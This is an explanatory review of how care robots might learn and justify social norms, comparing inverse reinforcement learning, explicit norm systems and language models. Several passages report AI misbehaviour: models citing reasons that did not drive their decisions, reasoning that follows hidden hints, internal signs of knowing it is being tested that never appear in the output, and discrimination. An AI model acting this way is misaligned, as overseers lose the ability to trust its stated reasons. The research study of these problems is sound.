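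Arnold and colleagues replied that people judge an action by more than the visible behaviour. They also consider what the agent intended, what reasons it had, which norms applied and what it could have done instead. Someone in a queue might say how they learned to queue, that they want a ticket, or that this is how a queue works, and only the last of these refers to the norm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

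1. A robot among people must follow norms whose demands depend on what happened earlier.
2. It must be able to say what else it could have done and why it did not.
3. People must be able to question its reasons and correct it while it is acting.
4. Inverse reinforcement learning yields only a reward for each situation and action. Such a reward cannot express demands that depend on the past, does not show why the observed person avoided the alternatives, and contains no norm that anyone could cite or change.
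5. Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore not enough by itself, and the robot needs explicit norms.

Arnold and colleagues support the claim about the past with a proof. Their example has three abstract states, arranged like a kitchen and a laundry joined by a corridor. Suppose a robot must always carry on through the corridor to the other room, so that the right move there depends on which room it came from. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. For any such reward, some fixed policy, which always makes the same move in the same state, does at least as well as every other policy, so no such reward can single out the correct behaviour. Arnold and colleagues say a robot with a fixed policy would break the norms half the time. In this layout it would do even worse, because a robot that always turned towards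 the laundry would go back and forth between the laundry and the corridor and never return to the kitchen.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested a similar problem in simulation. A care robot should give care if the person's latest signal gave consent and withhold it if that signal withdrew consent. The person signals only occasionally, and the robot's description of its situation leaves out earlier signals. The learner watched 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. In all 500 trials, it did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of the time steps, about the same as choosing at random.

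Kasenberg and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, adding the latest signal to the robot's description of its situation, would require designers to know in advance which parts of the past matter. They consider this almost the same as knowing the norm. If the robot stored its whole history instead, it would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise. They concede that a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, might learn what to remember, but they doubt that anything so hard to interpret is suitable for ethics.

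Their own method searches for a short temporal-logic formula that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour does. They report no result for this method on the consent task. It could express the norm, but they expect that finding the norm would take a long time.

Arnold and colleagues also warn that a learner picks up the faults of the people it watches. In their example, a trinket costs a simulated shopper $30 and is worth $60 to it, and getting caught stealing carries a penalty of 100. Buying earns 30, while stealing earns 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing earns more whenever that chance is below about 30%. A robot that learned from this shopper would learn to steal. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that any method of learning morality by observation has this problem.

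They considered it intractable to hard-code morality, so instead of returning to rules alone they proposed a hybrid, in which the robot seeks the highest reward only among the actions that satisfy its stated norms as far as possible. On a small grid with two goals, for example, a norm forbids the goal that is easier to reach, and the robot learns the route to the other. Norms could come from spoken instruction or from programs that infer them from examples. Stated norms would also spare the robot from trying a dangerous act, such as stabbing someone, to find out that it is wrong. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023), which came from outside the Tufts group, also recommends combining stated moral principles with reinforcement learning.

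### What changes when the evidence is text

Russell had already described a wider source of evidence than watching people. He told Quanta Magazine that books, films and the web record people's attitudes to actions as well as the actions, including who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why. In an essay for Edge he compares this with customary international law, which is based on what states usually do out of a sense of obligation. Arnold and colleagues cite the interview but argue only against learning from behaviour. They had some reason to, since Russell names human behaviour as the best source of information about human values in his slides for a talk, *AI: The Story So Far*.

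Much of the 2017 argument does not apply to a language model, which learns from this kind of written record. People write down the medicines norm, argue about exceptions to it and explain why someone was wrong to break it, so text contains evidence about prohibitions and rejected alternatives that behaviour alone rarely provides. The proof about the past does not apply either, because a language model can use earlier events included in its prompt. A weaker form of the problem remains. If a resident withdrew consent an hour ago and the program that assembles the prompt leaves this out, the model is in the same position as the learner in the consent test.

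The warning about bad examples applies to text as much as to behaviour. Arnold and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that sounded like a Nazi supporter soon after its release on Twitter.

The objection about reasons also still applies to language models, though in a modified form. Briggs and colleagues argue that systems that never represented a principle cannot justify their decisions by it. A language model can easily write a sentence that cites a norm, but nothing guarantees that the norm played a part in the decision. Scheutz and colleagues made this point about neural networks in general, and warned that explanations composed afterwards could be "outright 'deceptive'". The program in the mug demonstration avoids this problem because it builds the reason from the rule that blocked the action.

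The complaint that nobody can inspect or change what the system has learned applies better to a large neural network than to simple inverse reinforcement learning. In the consent test, the learned reward depended on only six features, so a person could have read and adjusted it, but could not have learned from the numbers why care was right or wrong.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. If learned rewards are not enough, a robot needs something more, but explicit norms are only one candidate. They have gaps too. Arnold and Scheutz write in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that neither logic-based nor data-based proposals have yet dealt with the spirit of a norm, which a rigid reading often misses.

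Russell's alternative is a robot that asks people what they value. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot's only aim is to achieve what the person values, but only the person knows what that is. The robot therefore has an incentive to ask questions and explore cautiously, and the person has an incentive to teach it instead of carrying on as usual. In the Edge essay, Russell suggests making the machine averse to risk, so that before any serious action it would talk with people at length and study their literature and history. Such a robot might well consult a nurse about the pills even if it had no norm about medicines.

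Russell accepts that the problem is hard in practice. People are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, their values vary by region, and small errors in a machine's values might do more harm as the machine becomes more capable. The robot would also have to know when to ask. A care home could not use one that consulted a nurse about every cup of tea, so it would need some way to recognise that a pill bottle is more serious.

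## 2023–2024: The case against a language model as the robot's source of norms

By 2023, a developer could ask a language model whether a request for a pill bottle is more serious than a request for tea and immediately get a sensible answer. The researchers who build explicit norm systems responded mainly in a 2023 position paper on "Scarecrows" by Williams and colleagues and in an interview Scheutz gave to Tufts Now in April 2024.

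### Models as temporary stand-ins

In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a common kind of robotics experiment, a hidden person does part of the robot's work, such as transcribing speech, so that the researchers can study something else. Williams and colleagues say a language model can fill the same role, and they call a model used this way a Scarecrow. One robot could contain several Scarecrows, whereas using several hidden people would be impractical. But they think a Scarecrow that works well in an experiment may still be unfit for a product, much as a robot that relied on a hidden person would be.

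They concede that people, too, are often opaque, inconsistent and hard to replicate exactly, and that researchers use them as hidden operators anyway. But this concession is about research methods, and a care home need not accept the same faults in a robot's rules about medicines.

Williams and colleagues object mainly that language models are "not designed for accuracy or normative adherence". The models produce fluent text, but some of it is false and, despite safeguards, some is racist, sexist or otherwise offensive. Williams and colleagues call this output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth. They consider it especially dangerous in robots because robots can be very persuasive and can influence people's moral judgments.

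They also object that a model trained on internet text would give robots the internet's default voice, which is white and male, just as robot designers were starting to involve the communities that would live with their robots. This matters because norms, as Malle and colleagues define them, belong to a community, and one care home's rule about visitors, for example, may appear nowhere on the internet.

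The risks depend on what the robot uses the language model for. Williams and colleagues are most worried about uses where bias could affect the robot's speech, where errors could do harm and where people need explanations. Responding to norm violations, one of the stages at which they say these risks can arise, meets all three conditions. A robot's refusal could reflect prejudice against a visitor, cite a rule that does not exist, or leave the visitor without a true reason. A model that only translates tasks into temporal logic has almost no opportunity to produce hate speech, but it could still change a norm by confusing "always" with "eventually".

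Williams and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report which model, version and prompts they used, why they did not build the component properly, what the ethical risks are, and whether the model is a stand-in or a permanent part. They also write that refusing tools that work well for their purpose would be "dangerously reactionary".

### Training on human feedback

Developers were already training chatbots to behave acceptably in 2023, so "not designed for normative adherence" was only partly true. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the model so that its answers score well with that program. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) doubt that this can teach a robot norms. They ask how many comparisons it would take to capture "wait for your turn" or "show her some respect",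 and whether a thousand would be enough. A preference between two equally bad actions means little, and if people instead give each action a moral score, they may disagree too much to provide a clear signal.

How many comparisons a model needs is an empirical question, and a model trained on a lot of text about queues may need few. The objection about disagreement is harder to answer with more data. An average of many people's ratings is not the norm of any particular community, and it hides how much the raters disagreed. The explicit systems at least use a separate interval to represent uncertainty from disagreement.

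### Norm alignment and the demand for guarantees

In Tufts Now, Scheutz argues for "norm alignment" by describing norms as a way for a society to regulate itself, more than as individual assessments. It would therefore not be enough for a robot to learn its owner's preferences.

He adds that these principles "are not written down", which would make text a poor source of norms if it were literally true. But Russell had already pointed out how much people write about one another's conduct, so the written record is only incomplete. The article itself suggests that a hospital robot facing a locked supply closet might benefit from a model trained on text about locked doors. Some of that text is about burglary, so the robot would still need to know which methods the hospital allows.

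Scheutz warns that nobody can be sure of output built from likely patterns. This warning applies to a model that errs once in a million answers as well as to one that errs once in ten. It also applies to nurses, cameras and DIARC's own parser. It counts against language models in particular only if whatever decides what a robot may do must come with a guarantee.

Scheutz argued for that premise in a talk in Vienna in March 2025. According to TU Wien CAIML's *Autonomous AI-Enabled Robots need Ethical Guardrails with Guarantees*, he said it is dangerous and reckless to let foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, generate a robot's actions without any checks. He accepted that they have many uses in robots but said they should never be solely in charge. He also wanted provable guarantees from methods such as model checking, instead of estimates from sampling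 a model's behaviour.

If a robot handles 1,000 randomly chosen test requests without a violation, we can be 95% confident that its violation rate on requests of that kind is below about 0.3%. Model checking instead starts from a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings and computes the probability that the robot will ever reach a forbidden state. The result covers every sequence of events in the description, including those that no tester thought of. But it doesn't show that the description is correct, so even with a valid proof, the robot could still give pills to a stranger it mistakes for a nurse.

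### The argument from stability

No single paper sets out the whole critique. Assembled from several of them, it consists of four arguments, about stability, inspectability, justification and accountability. The argument from stability is as follows:

1. A norm covers a kind of case, so a robot should give the same verdict whenever the relevant facts are the same.
2. A language model's verdict can change when someone rewords the request, runs the model again or installs a new version.
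3. These changes need not alter any relevant fact.
4. A model's verdicts are therefore not a dependable statement of the norm.

Williams and colleagues support the second premise by noting that separate runs can produce very different results and that performance differs between versions in ways that are hard to see. An early pilot study, *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024), found that a model's ability to identify norms depended on the prompt.

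For repeated runs, fixed settings are the best reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "decline" a probability of 0.98 and "hand over the bottle" a probability of 0.02, and that the program picks between them at random with those probabilities. Over 50 independent requests, the chance of at least one hand-over is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the program always takes the most probable answer and the developer keeps the same version of the model, the robot declines all 50. Small differences in how computers round numbers can occasionally change an answer, but engineers can control most of those differences.

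The setting that made the robot dependable in the first case does not protect against rewording. Suppose another visitor says she is "just picking up Mum's tablets", and this wording lowers the probability of declining to 0.45. The robot will now wrongly hand over the bottle every time, because the setting always selects the most probable response.

However, some rewordings should change the verdict. "Mum's tablets" suggests the visitor is the resident's daughter, which might matter. Someone has to decide which differences count, and an explicit norm records that decision in its context. If the norm covers "anyone who is not nursing staff", it applies equally to the daughter and the stranger. An explicit system still has to translate the visitor's words, and it may translate two wordings differently. But any error appears in a short statement that a person can compare with the request, and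 the norm stays the same.

Defenders of language models can also point out that nurses are inconsistent. Care homes deal with this by writing down the medicines rule and training staff to follow it, so the comparison partly supports the critics too.

### The argument from inspectability

In the Tufts Now interview, Scheutz describes machine learning as adding more data and seeing what the system learns, without understanding what allows it to answer questions that it has not met before. The argument from inspectability builds on this complaint:

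1. To check or correct a robot's norm, a person has to be able to find it.
2. An explicit system stores each norm as a separate statement.
3. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and no separate item among them is the medicines norm.
4. Nobody can therefore check or correct that norm in the model as they could in an explicit system.

Arnold and Scheutz conclude that adaptability, even with massive amounts of training data, does not excuse opacity. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, add that an explicit system can identify its norms even when they conflict, whereas a system that has learned only which action to choose has no representation of the conflict. Their point concerns reinforcement learning and applies only partly to language models, which can at least describe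 a conflict between norms.

Scheutz and Little's own program can produce norms that are easy to read but false. It observes expert shoppers in a simulated supermarket. If they all take the same action in a given state, the program records that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it records each of them as permitted. It treats anything it has not observed as forbidden. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that a supposed obligation may just be the best move, so the program could list turning left at the milk as a duty. But a person who reads the list can notice this entry and delete it.

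A developer can also write norms into a language model's prompt, where anyone with access can read them. This partly meets the second premise, but it does not let the developer find the step at which the medicines norm determined the answer, or confirm that there was such a step.

In *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI, and LeCun, a machine-learning researcher, share much of the critique but reject the complaint about opacity. They point out that people trust one another on the basis of past conduct, without examining anybody's brain. They object instead that chatbots conform loosely to norms without being bound by them, since a chatbot has no reputation to protect and feels no shame. This arguably makes inspection more important for machines, because if disapproval doesn't affect a robot, people need some other way to correct it.

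Visitors usually cannot tell what kind of system a robot uses. In *Hidden Scarecrows*, Mott and Williams report an online study in which 200 people watched videos of a robot responding to questionable requests, such as to help someone cheat or to tamper with another person's payment information. In their written comments, some participants assumed that the robot had learned from data, others assumed that it followed a rubric or chose its replies from a database, and some realised that it could be either. An explicit norm base therefore helps visitors only if someone tells them that the robot has one.

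### Reading a model's internal states

The strongest reply on inspectability is that researchers have become better at reading what happens inside neural networks, and the Tufts laboratory has contributed to this. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied OpenVLA, a model that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and directly outputs the movements of a robot arm. It is built on a Llama 2 language model, which has 32 layers. Counting the input layer, researchers can examine the model at 33 points, each with a list of 4,096 numbers.

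For each layer, the team trained two linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from these numbers which statements about the scene are true. One probe covered statements about objects, such as on(bowl, plate), and the other covered statements about actions, such as grasped(bowl) and should-move-towards(plate). In ten simulated tasks, OpenVLA picked up a bowl and put it on a plate. The team recorded five successful attempts at each task and kept some aside for testing. Accuracy was above 90% for most layers, but clearly lower for the input layer.

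The researchers then sent the predictions to DIARC, which stored them as symbolic beliefs. DIARC can use these beliefs to track the arm's progress and detect contradictions, such as a bowl being both on the plate and in the drawer. Lu and colleagues suggest that DIARC might later intervene when it detects one.

The researchers acknowledge that the test was easy. Only two bowls changed position between tasks, and the destination was always the plate. The team also removed only statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the recorded moments, so a statement that was true 5% of the time would have remained. A probe that always answered "false" would have been right about it 95% of the time. An accuracy above 90% is therefore only modest evidence that the layers contain the information.

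The probes also looked for objects and actions, not norms. Even should-move-towards(plate) describes the arm's next subgoal, not a duty. To train a probe for "this would break the medicines norm", researchers would need many correctly labelled scenes, so someone would first have to state the norm or judge every scene. A working probe would show that the model contained the information, but not that the information influenced the arm.

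More recent tools do not need a list of labels. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The first turns a language model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone, which works only if the description carries a lot of information. Training did not explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they pointed to cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although this did not appear in its output. The team used independent methods to check such findings.

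In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe preliminary improvements to another tool, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. With such a tool, an inspector might find out whether the model represented something like "not authorised" before the care-home robot declined.

These tools still fall well short of an inspectable set of norms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand a network's mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on this method. But the team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, according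 to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). An inspector can thus learn a good deal about what a model represented at a given moment, but cannot list its norms or change one and be sure that the others stay the same.

### The argument from justification

Perfect inspection would not satisfy the critics entirely, because it would reveal causes, not justifications. A robot might correctly report that it handed over the pills because that action had the highest score, which would justify nothing. The argument from justification is about the reasons that a model gives in words:

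1. To justify a decision, a robot must cite a norm that actually played a part in it.
2. A language model produces its stated reason in the same way as any other text, which does not guarantee that the cited norm played such a part.
3. A good reason from a model is therefore not necessarily the reason for what the robot did.

Researchers have tested how far such reasons can be trusted, mostly by studying chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate text that many models generate before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a precise definition. If P is the prompt, C the reasoning and A the answer, then reasoning is faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning, P → C → A, with no direct shortcut P → A. This involves three conditions:

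- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer.
- Completeness: the reasoning includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose the care-home robot's prompt mentions the visitor's nationality, and the robot declines the request, citing only the medicines norm. If it would have agreed to the same request from a visitor of another nationality, its reasoning is incomplete, even though the norm is real and the refusal correct. This is a practical concern because King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that every model in one study was prone to discrimination when it had access to personal information.

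Experiments have found many shortcuts of this kind. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt, and models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers ask for an answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) calls the problem a structural gap between the reasoning a model reports and the factors behind its output, but adds that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

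Some evidence also favours the models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work which found that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. But a model sometimes continues to generate reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. Its reasoning about simple norms may therefore be less trustworthy, since it can probably decline the pill-bottle request without any intermediate reasoning. A hard conflict between several norms might produce more trustworthy reasoning because the model would need to work through it.

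That advantage may shrink as models improve, because the more a model can work out internally, the fewer of its decisions depend on text that people can read. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Training might also help. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, describes a test that changes the factors in the prompt that the model's reasoning presented as decisive. If the robot declined because the visitor was not on the nursing staff, the test replaces the visitor with a nurse and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. One could also change the visitor's nationality, which should not affect the answer. Developers can use the same comparison as a training signal. A model that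 passed many such tests would give reasons that predict its behaviour, which may be more useful to a care-home manager than a complete account of how it works internally.

People, too, often make up reasons after they have acted, and nobody disqualifies nurses for this, which is a good reply to anyone who demands that a stated reason always be the true cause. But a nurse who cites the medicines rule also commits herself to it, and her colleagues can hold her to it later. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that people can assess a model's output in this way, but that the model takes on no commitments. A program with explicit norms takes on none either, but it contains the rule that produced its refusal, and that rule will continue to apply unless somebody changes it.

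### The argument from accountability

The argument from accountability concerns what people can do after a mistake:

1. When a robot does something wrong, people should be able to trace the fault to something that a responsible person set and can correct.
2. With explicit norms, they may find a missing rule, a badly chosen weight or a false belief.
3. When a model supplies the norms, the fault may come from the training text, the human ratings, the prompt or the random choice of words.
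4. People may therefore be unable to trace the fault to any norm that someone set and can correct.

People are still responsible, because somebody chose the model and put it in the robot. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) suggests that models could still help people debate what went wrong and decide on a remedy.

### What better models could change

Some critics believe that better models would not solve the problem. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation, including language models trained on human feedback, cannot be governed by norms. It also argues that no finite list of rules can capture a norm, because circumstances vary endlessly. If both claims are true, explicit norm systems fail too.

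Arnold and Scheutz partly accept the point about rules. Someone told to stay behind the line on a subway platform should not stand between the line and the track, even though the words might allow it. They therefore want robots to combine common-sense inference with learning from data. A robot would learn to recognise contexts, learn explicit norms for each context, choose a consistent set of norms to follow and then look for the best permitted action. They describe the first three steps as open research problems. They also accept that a robot might represent norms as natural-language embeddings, lists of numbers that encode a text's meaning. This would make norms more flexible but lose some of the readability the critics value, because nobody can read a norm directly from such a list.

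Several of the objections depend on how well current models perform. Better models may give more consistent verdicts on reworded requests, and better training may make their stated reasons more faithful. Other objections apply to any language model of the present kind, however accurate. Such a model has no separate entry for each norm, the way it generates text does not tie its stated reasons to its decisions, and a good test record does not prove that it will handle every future request correctly. How much these limits matter still depends on performance, since a care home might reasonably accept a model without such proof if it made far fewer mistakes than the home's nurses.

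Improving a model's accuracy does less to answer the accountability argument than it does to answer the others. Even if the model is almost always right, the home has no written norm to correct when it is wrong. The home can solve this by changing how it uses the model rather than the model itself, for instance by having a nurse approve each norm the model drafts.

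## 2024–2025: Tests of whether a model gives the right reasons

A robot can correctly refuse a request but give the wrong reason. Suppose the care-home robot tells the visitor that it cannot hand over the pill bottle because the resident is asleep. The visitor may reasonably conclude that she can have the pills once the resident wakes up. Most experiments on this problem test whether a reason suits the situation and how people respond to it. These tests don't establish whether the reason also reflects the model's actual processing.

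### GPT-4 and eight improper commands

Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, wrote eight short scenarios in which somebody tells a robot to do something that would break a norm. For each scenario, they wrote five possible replies in which the robot agrees, refuses without giving a reason, or refuses with a contextual reason, a role reason, or both. A contextual reason is a fact about the situation, and a role reason is about what a good teacher or friend would do. For example, when a student asks a robot teacher for an exam answer, the contextual reason is "I'm proctoring an exam" and the role reason is that a good teacher does not give students answers.

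The researchers gave each scenario and its replies to a 2023 version of GPT-4. They asked it to rank the replies from most to least appropriate and to explain the ranking. GPT-4 never put agreement in its top three. It ranked agreement last in seven scenarios and fourth in the other, and it ranked the refusal without a reason third or fourth. The reasons it preferred were often not the ones people used when they wrote a reply themselves:

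| The robot's position and the command | Reason in GPT-4's top reply | What people tended to write |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: tell a subordinate to knock over a monitor | Role | Varied reasons |
| Assistant: assign extra tasks to its own supervisor | Role | Indirect refusals |
| Teacher: give a student an exam answer | Role and context | Context |
| Student: turn off the professor's laptop during a lecture | Role and context | Varied reasons |
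| Pharmacy teammate: dispense medicine the patient has already received | Context | Context |
| Project teammate: change an absent member's peer evaluation | Role | Varied reasons |
| Friend: hide an important meeting from someone who missed it | Role and context | Context |
| Friend: order carrot cake for someone who hates it | Role and context | Context |

The pharmacy was the scenario in which GPT-4 ranked agreement fourth. The refusal it ranked last said that a good teammate will not help another teammate dispense medication. That reason is bad, since good teammates do help with this. But GPT-4 ranked giving a patient a second dose above a badly explained refusal, and a pharmacist would surely prefer the refusal.

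Wen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is good at identifying commands that break norms. Their test supports this only weakly, because every command in it broke a norm. A program that refused everything would have passed, so the results don't show how often GPT-4 would refuse a harmless request. The test also had only eight scenarios, and a model that agreed to 30% of norm-breaking commands would still have about a 6% chance of refusing all eight.

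### How people rated the replies

The researchers then recruited 100 people online and randomly assigned each to one scenario, with 12 or 13 people per scenario. Participants said whether the robot should comply and whether the role, the context or both equally were the most important information to give. They also wrote their own reply for the robot and rated GPT-4's top reply on a five-point scale. The questions presented that reply as the robot's and did not mention a language model.

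Of the 100 participants, 81 thought the robot should refuse. Some of the others believed that a robot should obey people whatever they ask.

Participants and GPT-4 agreed much less about reasons. Only 36 participants chose the kind of information that GPT-4's top reply contained, close to the third expected from random choice. But the participants also disagreed with one another: 33 chose context, 23 chose role and 44 chose both. Always choosing "both" would therefore have matched more participants than GPT-4 did. Part of the mismatch reflects disagreement among people, which no model could have removed.

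When participants wrote their own replies, 57 of those who wanted a refusal gave a reason. Of these, 32 mentioned the context and 12 mentioned a role, while only 8 used words such as "ethical", "rules" or "fair". This counts slightly against the critics, who want a robot to cite the norm itself. However, "I'm proctoring an exam" works as a reason because everyone already knows the norm about exams. A visitor who doesn't know the care home's norm about medicines would need the robot to state it.

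Some participants avoided a flat refusal. One had the robot offer to help the student understand the exam question, and another had it ask why anyone needed to knock over the monitor. GPT-4 could only rank prepared replies, so the experiment did not test what reasons it would have written itself. Some of the replies it ranked were also poor. For example, "I cannot do it because Mark is not here" implies that the robot would change Mark's evaluation if he were in the room.

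Despite the disagreement about reasons, 80 participants rated GPT-4's top reply "appropriate" or "highly appropriate", and only 9 rated it inappropriate. The average rating was 4.05 out of 5. Wen and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit statistical models with and without a given effect. Whether participants agreed with GPT-4 about complying clearly affected their ratings (Bayes factor of about 135). Those who thought the robot should refuse rated its refusal 4.21 on average, while those who thought it should comply rated it 3.37. Agreement about the reason seemed to make no difference. The data were 3.8 times more likely under models without that effect, which is moderate evidence against it.

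### When a poor reason is good enough

Wen and colleagues suggest that people may accept a robot's refusal as long as it contains some relevant information, and that the robot may persuade people because they assume it knows more about the situation than they do. Either would worry the critics, because visitors who accept a refusal whatever the reason will seldom question a wrong one, and the care home's manager may never hear about the error. DIARC builds its reasons from its rules, so a wrong reason from DIARC at least points to a wrong rule or belief.

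The experiment does not show that the robot persuaded anyone, because the researchers did not ask participants for their own views again after they read the reply. Every top reply also contained something relevant, so nobody rated a plainly bad reason. Wen and colleagues think it more likely that people mainly rated the decision to refuse.

There is also evidence that people do not believe everything a robot tells them. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied how people respond when a robot justifies an offer. One justification, about eating cookies with friends, seemed plausible from a human but not from a robot. When the robot gave it, people suspected hidden drawbacks, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies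 with more than 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones. An absurd reason may well put people on their guard, so a plausible but wrong reason, such as the one about the sleeping resident, is more dangerous because it doesn't sound odd.

Wen and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. Language models may be reasonable as a "first line of defense" for identifying commands that break norms, but developers should not rely on them to reject every such command.
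2. GPT-4 may be a poor choice for generating a robot's explanations.
3. Developers should not rely on language models to reason about why an action is appropriate or inappropriate.
4. Developers should not present systems based on language models as authoritative or persuasive.

The third recommendation goes well beyond the evidence, because it covers all language models and the experiment tested only one, on prepared replies. The fourth would be sensible for any robot, since people who accept a poor reason from a language model would probably also accept one from a badly written rule.

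### No reason, a cause or a norm

In an earlier study, *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot* (2023), Momen, De Visser and colleagues had people put questions to Delphi, a model trained to answer moral queries, which gave no reasons for its answers. Some participants met it as a humanlike robot and others as a web page. They rated both versions highly on moral competence and trustworthiness, but they found Delphi lacking because it could not justify its judgments, and they had little intention of relying on such a system in future.

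Current chatbots readily give reasons, so users would rarely have this complaint about them. But Delphi's users could see that reasons were missing, which was a useful warning sign. Users don't get that warning from a fluent but mistaken justification, because it looks complete.

*A Robot's Justifications, but not Explanations, Mitigate People's Moral Criticism and Preserve Their Trust* (Malle and Phillips, 2023) covers robots in moral dilemmas, where both acting and not acting may break a norm. According to Hanson, Briggs and colleagues in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Malle and Phillips found that justifications based on norms reduced blame and preserved trust, while correct explanations that gave only causes did not. In the painkiller case, a causal explanation might be that the wireless connection failed and the robot went ahead without permission.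 A justification would be that relieving severe pain mattered more than waiting for permission. Both could be true, but only the justification gives the supervisor a principle to accept or reject.

Hanson, Wen, Williams and colleagues asked what a robot should say when a command is both wrong and too difficult. Their videos show a small Nao robot standing between two people, one of whom is asleep. The other tells the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each action is harder for the robot than the one before, and each change of contents makes the act more wrong, which gives nine combinations of difficulty and wrongness.

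Each of 97 participants watched three of the nine commands. After each command they saw four replies and chose the one they preferred:

| Content of the refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| Normative reason only | 132 |
| Normative reason and lack of ability | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| Lack of ability only | 13 |

Participants preferred a reply that gave the normative reason in 89% of cases. They were almost evenly divided on whether the robot should also mention its lack of ability. Some thought this weakened the moral point, since how well the robot can aim should not decide whether it throws liquid at someone. Others wanted to know what the robot could do, or hoped that mentioning its limits would discourage people from asking again. There was extremely strong statistical evidence that neither the difficulty nor the wrongness of the command affected these preferences.

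Hanson and colleagues conclude that robots should always give the normative reason when they refuse a command, and should add information about their abilities selectively. The result may not extend to trivial norms, because participants rated even the mildest commands as fairly wrong, averaging 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Participants had also read about the robot's abilities beforehand, so they had less need for the robot to explain them. The experiment measured which reply people liked, not what they would believe or do after hearing it.

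The finding also exposes a weakness in the 2022 program by Scheutz and colleagues, which reports a lack of ability before it checks norms. If someone with authority told that robot to throw hot coffee at a sleeping person, it would reply only that it does not know how to throw, which was the least popular kind of reply in the experiment. A designer could easily fix this by making the program finish all its checks before it answers. With separate records for norms and abilities, the program can also distinguish the two kinds of reason.

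### Why matching people's verdicts is not enough

Wen and colleagues compared reasons as well as decisions, which many tests of language models do not. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' moral competence. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Only 33 asked for justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict.

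Snoswell and colleagues argue that a model can match human verdicts without being morally competent. For example, two hypothetical care-home robots might both refuse a visitor who asks for pills, one because the visitor is not on the nursing staff and the other because it refuses any request containing the word "pills". Both would score 100% on a test where every visitor asks for pills. But the second robot would also refuse a nurse who asks for pills, and it would give a stranger a bottle of "tablets". A tester who sees only the verdicts cannot tell the robots apart without thinking of a case like these.

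Written test scenarios also spare the model from having to notice what matters, because they usually contain only a few sentences, nearly all of them relevant. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. They found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information, and only three that tested whether a model could tell when it needed more. The GPT-4 experiment has the same limitation. Its pharmacy scenario states that the robot has already dispensed the medicine, while a robot in a real pharmacy would have to remember this and realise that it mattered. The explicit systems had similar help in their demonstrations, such as a database that already recorded who owned the mug.

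Snoswell and colleagues also object that many moral questions have no single correct answer, because reasonable people disagree. Combining many people's judgments does not solve this, since the result depends on the method used and may be inconsistent. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it can give adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are understandable.

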